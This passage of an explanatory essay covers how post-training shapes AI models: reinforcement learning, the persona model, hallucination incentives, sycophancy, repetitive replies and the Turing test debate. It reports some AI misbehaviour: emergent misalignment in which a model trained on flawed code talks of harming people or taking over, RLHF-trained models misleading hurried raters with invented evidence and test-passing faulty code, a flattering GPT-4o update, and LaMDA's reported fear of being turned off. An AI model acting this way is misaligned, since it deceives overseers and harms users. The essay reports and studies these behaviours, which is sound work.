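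Developers now prepare for this with an extra stage, called mid-training, between the original training and post-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved a Qwen model but failed completely on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's earlier training on text rich in reasoning, which had given it habits such as checking its work. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks with the same amount of computation.

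The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly teaches a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally, but that it can also build new combinations of skills once the model sometimes succeeds. Most of this evidence comes from testing open models with at most 32 billion weights on mathematics or artificial tasks. The balance between these effects may differ for the largest commercial models, which have had far more post-training.

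### Is an assistant still just predicting the next word?

An assistant still produces its reply one token at a time from a list of probabilities. In this sense, "it just predicts the next word" is true of every system described so far.

It accurately describes the training target of base models and supervised fine-tuning, but not of the stages that follow. In the example with three replies, the third reply had a probability of 0.1 in the text the model learned from, but ends up with a probability of 0.34. The new figure is a trade-off between how probable the reply was and how much reward it earned, not an estimate of how often people write it. Similarly, the model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment opens with "Alright, I have this problem" because training rewarded complete responses that started that way, not because people usually begin a solution like that.

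*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives defenders of the slogan a reasonable reply. It shows that training with the penalty amounts to updating a belief on evidence, where the old model supplies the prior probabilities and the factor $e^{\,\text{reward}/\beta}$ acts as the evidence. On this view, the finished model still predicts text, but on the assumption that the text is good.

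The mathematics is correct, but it gives the slogan little support. One can describe almost any change to a model's probabilities as prediction under some new assumption, and here the reward determines that assumption. The equivalence also depends on the penalty, which developers often leave out when they reward correct answers. It is reasonable to say that an assistant predicts good replies, but this doesn't explain the important part, which is what counts as good.

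### The assistant as a character

A more informative version of this defence specifies whose words the model predicts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that a base model has to imitate many kinds of speaker, because its training text contains real people, fictional characters and fictional robots. Post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and the user mainly interacts with it. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they do not claim the idea is new.

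In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished a model that can continue any kind of text from the characters in that text. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a dialogue system is best described as playing a part, and that it need not have settled every detail of the part. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object before the questions begin, but a model can answer them without having picked one. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers.

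Marks and colleagues also claim that training a model on a response makes the model more like the sort of character who would give that response. This explains a strange result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and in unrelated conversations it then generated statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write the same code without the wider change, because an assistant that supplies flawed code on request is just doing what the user asked.

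Another experiment used no examples of the behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, applying a fact about the character that it had learned in training.

Some of the evidence comes from assistants' statements about themselves. When asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model used the phrase "our ancestors". Another, which was running a small vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This evidence is weaker, since a model trained on human writing might produce such phrases without representing any character.

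Studies of hidden states provide a better test. One found a direction, called the Assistant Axis, that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing a post-trained model's hidden states away from the Assistant along this direction seemed to make the model stop identifying as an AI assistant. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it corresponds to helpful, professional people, so post-training doesn't appear to have built the character from nothing.

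Marks and colleagues are confident that this picture is useful but unsure how complete it is. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves those goals. People often draw this second view as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

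Some of their observations fit the first view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the line as if it were part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

Other observations don't fit a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for a harmless task about dice if it lands heads or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to predict the user's next word. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it normally prefers, while its base model typically put the odds near even, as you would expect for a coin flip.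 Perhaps the Assistant's preferences influence everything the model writes, or perhaps the model has preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles which explanation is right.

Marks and colleagues also doubt the strictest version of their idea, which holds that all post-training works like supplying evidence about a character. Some internal features exist only in post-trained models, although one study put them at under 1% of the total. Experiments on whether post-training teaches new skills have had mixed results. In one, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The more post-training adds, the less reason there is to expect everything an assistant does to come from a character in the original text. Marks and colleagues expect this to matter more as developers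 scale up post-training. They write that they didn't notice their model predicting less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement to support that impression.

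## Why can replies that people approve of still be wrong, flattering or alike?

Preference training makes a model produce what its raters reward, including things they reward by mistake. Raters can miss a false claim, such as the one LaMDA made about Miró, and they may like a reply because it agrees with them or sounds familiar. A reward model learns these habits along with the raters' better judgements, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the habits.

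### Confident errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make these errors even if every sentence it learned from were true.

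Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones, with the language model as judge. It accepts a statement if its probability is above $1/F$, where $F$ is the number of possible false statements. If $T$ is the number of possible true ones, then

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{T}{F} - \delta.$$

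The error rate is how often the model's own output is false. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of real text.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and $\delta$ is zero. The judge is therefore wrong about all the true statements, which are half the test, and its misjudgement rate is 1/2. The formula then gives the model a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

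A base model could avoid the error by always producing "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly, because people write that far less often. It would also have a large $\delta$, which training on prediction pushes towards zero.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how common these errors should be. The share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next fact will be one the sample doesn't contain. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

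The estimate applies only to facts that follow no pattern. It doesn't explain why models have so often invented references to books and articles, since real references usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may make these errors because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even someone with a 1 in 365 chance of being right should guess. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns on average

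$$p - (1-p)L.$$

A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.6 points if wrong answers carry no penalty, 0.2 if the penalty is 1 point, and −0.6 if it is 3. "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing therefore gives a better average score only when the chance of being right, $p$, is above $L/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the penalty. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the other gave partial credit at most. In its basic form, reinforcement learning on checkable answers also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" scores no more than a wrong answer.

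*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the question, so that the model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk. The paper tries this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions. It also tests a remedy in which a model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The error rates in the table can be calculated from the published scores, because with a penalty of 1 the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

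| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check prevented many wrong answers but also some right ones, so all four models scored worse on the usual measure. When the question included the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer nothing. This is clear evidence of overconfidence, since the instructions included the penalty for a mistake.

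The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful remedy, but not that it caused the guessing. Without the check, Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions and Gemini about 1%, although their developers compete on mostly the same leaderboards. Other training choices must therefore also affect how often a model guesses.

These models date from late 2025. The website Live in the Future gives a newer, second-hand figure: GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right on another knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate appears to be a share of only the questions the model didn't get right. If so, it gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of all questions.

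OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. That is right in principle, but to decline at the right moments, a model needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be for them, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a model that does well when the penalties for mistakes are stated may still judge the risk badly in conversation.

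### Agreement and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

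OpenAI released the update after it did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake above a correct one.

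In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who talked to a flattering model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training on such ratings would raise the model's scores while making it worse for its users.

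The evidence is mixed, though. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model wrote two replies to each question that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. People chose the flattering reply only about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

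The flattery in that study was quite blatant. One sample reply includes the phrase "just as your insightful question suggests". People may well recognise this as flattery and still enjoy hearing that they were right in an argument with a friend, which would reconcile the two results. The high figure for the model judges is worrying in any case, because developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and this could add flattery that people didn't ask for.

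Reward models chose flattering replies about as often as people did, but often for different questions. The overall rate can hide this, since two judges who each pick the flattering reply half the time could disagree about every pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Retraining reward models on examples that marked the reply with the exaggerated feature as the worse one reduced this to 32.5%.

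Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because it is well argued. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether models had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems. They compared the same models before and after training on human feedback.

After the training, people found the models' output more convincing, but it was correct no more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the few tests people had time to write. The training rewarded approval, and although nobody had trained the models to mislead, raters in a hurry can approve of a persuasive mistake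 as readily as a correct answer.

The short time limit probably made the effect larger, but raters in real projects also have limited time. Better checking is therefore more promising than asking raters to try harder. A program could be run through a thorough set of tests, and a factual claim could be checked with a search like the one LaMDA used. A question about how to handle a quarrel has no such check, so agreement is likely to remain a problem there.

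### Too alike, and sometimes too varied

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the answers were versions of two metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. A rater who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to mark it down. The repetition is visible only across many replies, which raters who judge one prompt at a time never compare.

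Judging whether a model's replies are too alike requires knowing how varied people's replies are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match. If three possible replies have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that chance is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. The model's figure divided by the human one is above 1 if the model's replies match more often than people's do.

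On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios for structural similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and those below 1 mean that some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions, so language models don't inevitably produce similar answers. However, these models had at most about 4 billion weights, and the extra training taught them to imitate human answers rather than to produce answers that people approve of.

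Users can't always restore the variety by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side on questions about values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon took that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to.

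This happened mostly because the models had become worse at identifying which of two answers expressed the requested view, not because they refused. A little training on that task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default opinion mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, so the effect is probably weaker in commercial assistants, whose training combines many aims.

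Ordinary preference training can make a model's replies one-sided without anyone intending it, because it exaggerates majorities among raters. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty both keeps the output close to what was likely before and rewards variety, so giving it a low weight weakens both effects. Their remedy gives variety its own weight. If people's preferences between two replies were split 80% to 20%, and the replies started out equally likely, setting that weight to 1 would make them appear in the same proportions.

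In practice, a weight between that and the usual setting worked best, because too much variety lowered quality. Some disagreement among raters is noise, and following the majority filters it out. The method did have an advantage over raising the temperature. In a sample of stories about a doctor, an ordinarily trained model named her Amelia in both of its stories. When its temperature was raised to 1.4, one of its two stories broke down into fragments of computer code. The new method gave different names and stories, and the text remained readable.

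### How likelihood returns through the raters

Majority preferences can't fully explain why replies become more alike, because this also happens when raters see no difference in quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, attributes this to what it calls typicality bias. When two replies are equally correct, raters tend to prefer the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. Familiar wording is easier to read, and people often mistake that ease for quality.

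A reward model trained on such choices learns a mixture of quality and familiarity. In the simplest version,

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + \alpha \log \pi_0(\text{reply}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\alpha$ measures the strength of the bias. Training with the usual penalty multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_0}$ is just $\pi_0^{\alpha/\beta}$, the new probability is proportional to

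$$\pi_0(\text{reply})^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \times e^{\,\text{quality}/\beta}.$$

The old probability now has an exponent above 1, which makes likely replies even more likely. Suppose three equally good replies have old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 1, so the exponent is 2. Squaring gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that two sampled replies match rises from 0.46 to about 0.65.

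This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole replies, but the change is in the model's weights. The effect grows as the penalty weakens. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, within the usual range for the penalty, the exponent is 6 and the first reply's probability rises to 98.5%. The trained model then comes close to always choosing the most likely reply, which is often the dullest one it can produce.

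Raters' bias towards likely text is hard to separate from good judgement, and some of the preference is probably deserved. One of two equally correct replies can be clearer, and in the GPT-2 experiment on the likelihood trap, people's ratings rose with probability until the text became very predictable. Not all sameness comes from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study that traced one open model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 such stories in its post-training data.

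Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several replies with a probability for each, then draw one at random. Mozo Quesada and colleagues built on this to vary the names of fictional characters. Their program has the model write a story with blanks for the names and suggest several sets of names with probabilities. The program then picks a set, favouring names that the model hasn't used much before. Across 20 models, the average chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Simply banning the most overused names, such as Elara, shifted the repetition to other names and led the models to invent many that no real person has.

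These methods work around the bias but leave it in the reward. Collecting more ratings would not remove it either. Skobelev and colleagues note that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences can preserve their taste for conventional replies. Developers adopted human ratings because likelihood was a poor guide to a good reply, but if raters favour likely text, training on their approval makes likelihood part of the target again.

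## Does convincing conversation show understanding?

A single good reply is weak evidence of understanding, since a program could have looked it up in a list of prepared answers. A long conversation seems to be much better evidence, because each question can depend on the last answer and nobody can prepare for them all. The mathematician Alan Turing based a test on this idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and people still disagree about what passing it would show.

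### Turing's game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with one about a party game. A man and a woman sit in another room and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, the man tries to mislead, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

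Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these numbers are part of his prediction, not the test's criterion, though people often quote them as the pass mark.

In Turing's sample conversation, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about 30 seconds and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine in this game sometimes does better by hiding its strengths. Turing accepted that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a human, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could win.

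Turing's best argument answers the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that to equal a brain, a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up. The only evidence we have that other people think is of the same kind, and we normally accept it.

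### The man in the room

The philosopher John Searle rejected this evidence in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the questions or answers mean. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

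He later set the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that they handle symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most critics attack the third premise, which the story of the room is meant to support. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

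Defenders of the systems reply say that the man's head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. If someone asked about his favourite food in each language, they might get different answers. Searle thought this assumed what it had to prove. That objection is fair, but his own answer assumes that nothing inside the man can understand Chinese unless the man does, which the systems reply denies.

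In the robot reply, the program is put in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to things. Searle answered that this concedes his point, since it adds something to the program. He also argued that the cameras' signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he couldn't read.

Searle's argument applies to language models as much as to any other program, even though they learn their weights from text and nobody writes them a rulebook. It applies however well they talk, so no conversation could count against it. The difficulty for the argument is that brain cells don't know what their signals mean either. Searle held that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that programs lack these powers, but he never identified them.

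### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies, whatever the other person says. His objection doesn't depend on intuitions about meaning. He imagined programmers who list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

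The judge would find nothing wrong, but Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, intelligence and mere storage can produce the same behaviour, so we have to know how a machine produces its replies to tell whether it is intelligent. The argument only requires the machine to be conceivable.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that if the test is evidence of intelligence and not a definition of it, it matters a great deal whether anyone could build the machine. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so there are about $2^{300}$, or $2 \times 10^{90}$, likely ways for a judge to type 300 letters (about 50 words). The table needs an entry for each of them, which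 would be some 20 billion entries for each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

Any real machine that passes a long enough test must therefore have a more compact way of producing its replies, and that method would also have worked for many questions the judge didn't ask. Shieber compared this to interactive proofs in computer science, in which someone can become almost certain of a claim by asking unpredictable questions, without checking every case.

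The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be Block's machine. A model with 175 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies about 2.8 trillion bits. A table of that size couldn't cover even the first 50 letters of what a judge might type. The model could still rely on memorised fragments and rough rules of thumb, which take up much less space than whole conversations. How far the test rules these out depends on how long it lasts and how hard the judge tries.

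### People are easily convinced

Human judges may not test a program very hard. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT published a program called ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, swapped words like "my" and "your", and put the result into a template. "My boyfriend made me come here" became "Your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

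Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova, who study language and cognition, explained this reaction in The Conversation in 2022. When people hear or read language, they automatically build a mental model of the speaker's beliefs, feelings and goals. This normally works well because until recently all fluent language came from people. Mahowald and Ivanova argue that people do the same with text from a language model, even though there is no such speaker.

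Mahowald and Ivanova gave GPT-3 the phrase "Peanut butter and pineapples", and it continued that the two were a great combination of sweet and savoury. A reader might think the writer had tried it. When they then gave it "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because", GPT-3 continued just as fluently that "they both have a nutty flavor" and that the smooth peanut butter offsets the feathers' texture.

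The same habit also leads people to underestimate one another. Mahowald and Ivanova point out that listeners often judge people with foreign accents, stutters or less prestigious dialects to be less intelligent. Judging by fluency can therefore make people overestimate or underestimate a speaker's intelligence. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a newer model may well handle the feathers example better, but the bias is in the reader and won't go away as models improve.

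### What happens when people run the test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment close to Turing's version of the test. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. If judges can't tell the two apart, they should choose the machine about half the time.

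Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The first two, with 126 students and 158 people from an online panel, gave judges five minutes. A third, with 205 new participants, gave judges fifteen minutes. Some models received only a basic prompt saying they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. The table shows how often judges took each machine for the person.

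| System | Prompt | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | not tested |

Models given the persona prompt passed the Turing test, even when judges had three times as long to question them. But the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching it anything about the world, so the score can't measure how much the model understands. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a 1960s keyword-matching program, though GPT-4o can do far more. It presumably scored low because it wrote like an assistant.

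If judges couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person, it would have scored about 50%. It scored 73%, so they evidently noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Most of them made small talk, and they tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person. GPT-4.5 matched these expectations better than the actual people did. Dolan quotes Bergen as saying that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

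Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt from the same description of the game that the human players received. This avoided the possible objection that a persona written by the researchers had contributed to the model's performance. They ran the test in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and a wide gap between formal and colloquial forms. They had publicly predicted that the model would fail. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

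This result is more impressive than passing a five-minute chat, but 36 games are too few to establish that the judges performed at chance. Given the reported spread, the data are also compatible with a true rate of about 23 right and 10 wrong. The judges made mistakes similar to those in the American study. Relying on style made them do worse than guessing, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They did better when they probed known weaknesses of language models or asked about personal experience.

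Segersven and Henttonen think that Searle and Block underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes, because a convincing member of a community has to know many things that nobody writes down. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the right slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

Other formats give different results. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games with a model. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports speech tests that the machines still clearly failed. Listeners judged the best system human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. This result probably reflects the systems' voices more than their understanding.

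### LaMDA and two people at Google

The argument that convincing conversation shows understanding became publicly controversial with LaMDA, a Google model trained on ratings of whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. In the 2022 essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a vice president at Google, defended a bold version of the argument, claiming that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense".

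His evidence includes a story he told LaMDA about Alice, who puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves the room. Bob then sneaks in and hides them under a sofa cushion. When he asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer, but that Bob had hidden the glasses under the cushion. A good answer has to distinguish where the glasses are from where Alice thinks they are.

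In another exchange, Agüera y Arcas wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke". Asked what broke, LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he wrote that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. These examples are hand-picked, and stories like the one about Alice are common in psychology, so the training text probably contained many. The bowling ball pair is still a sensible check, because the grammar stays the same and only knowledge about the objects gives the right answer.

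In a quite different example, Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA for its favourite island, and it chose Crete. When he offered "Lambda Island" instead, it kept to its choice, replying that Crete was bigger and had the Palace of Knossos. LaMDA had never been to an island, and Agüera y Arcas admits that it was "bullshitting", but he adds that its developers had asked for this. By his account, "I'd have to say Hawaii" received positive feedback in training as an answer to the same question, and "I don't know" received negative feedback. LaMDA had no preferences to report, but its reply had to state one to count as specific.

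He replies to sceptics that we should drop the idea of fake understanding until someone knows how to distinguish it from the real kind. This is a reasonable challenge to people who deny that models understand but can't name anything that would change their minds. However, it assumes that the distinction has to show up in conversation. Block's machine could give the same replies as a person, but anyone who opened it would find the table. Researchers can test a claim about how a system produces its replies by looking inside it.

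In June 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, believed it was sentient, or able to feel. Lemoine published an edited transcript in which LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off, which it compared to death. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. The company said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found the evidence didn't support them.

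Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such models, called the claim that LaMDA was sentient "nonsense on stilts". He compared LaMDA to foreign Scrabble players who score points with English words without knowing what they mean. Marcus and Google were right that the transcript didn't show sentience. But the Scrabble comparison also implies that LaMDA had no grasp of what its words meant, and the transcript can't establish that either.

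### Why a model's word about itself counts for little

Lemoine's transcript shows why LaMDA's statements about itself are unreliable evidence. He told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed, which is the reply that best fits the context of a question like that. When asked what gave it joy, it mentioned time with friends and family, though it had neither.

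Testimony supports a claim only if the witness would be less likely to give it if the claim were false. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that a system has feelings. If a system with feelings would say it has them 90% of the time, and a system without feelings would say so 1% of the time, hearing it say so should raise your estimate to about 48%. If both kinds of system would say so 90% of the time, your estimate should stay at 1%.

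LaMDA's training moved it towards the second case. It learned first from text written by people, nearly all of whom talk as if they have feelings, and then from raters who rewarded specific and interesting replies. A moving description of loneliness would have scored well whether or not LaMDA felt anything. When Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA if it had a sense of smell, it said that it did and that it loved spring rain.

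But the estimate in the example doesn't fall below 1% either, because uninformative testimony gives no reason to change it. An assistant's denial that it has feelings is equally uninformative if its developers trained it to deny them.

The argument is also weaker against the evidence about Alice's glasses. When a model says where Alice will look, it demonstrates an ability rather than just claiming it, as it would by saying "I understand people's beliefs". A rater who reads the story carefully won't find a wrong answer sensible, so training a model to give sensible answers may be what teaches it to keep track of beliefs. The training may also teach it a shortcut that works only for familiar stories, and many varied questions are needed to tell the difference.

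Researchers have begun to check models' self-reports against facts they control. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey put the representation of a known concept into a model's hidden states and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed accordingly. They sometimes did, which suggests a limited and highly unreliable form of introspection. Such an experiment can show that a report depends on something inside the model, which a transcript alone cannot show.

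### Where the dispute stands

Researchers who study language now disagree mostly about what counts as competence with it. Lupyan thinks models have plainly learned to use language, and that use is what matters. Some critics object that models can't correctly diagram difficult sentences. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't either but is a highly competent speaker. He also asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are all too credulous to recognise mere parroting. That argument is weak, because some people credited even ELIZA with understanding. Many ChatGPT users may also care only whether the answers are useful.

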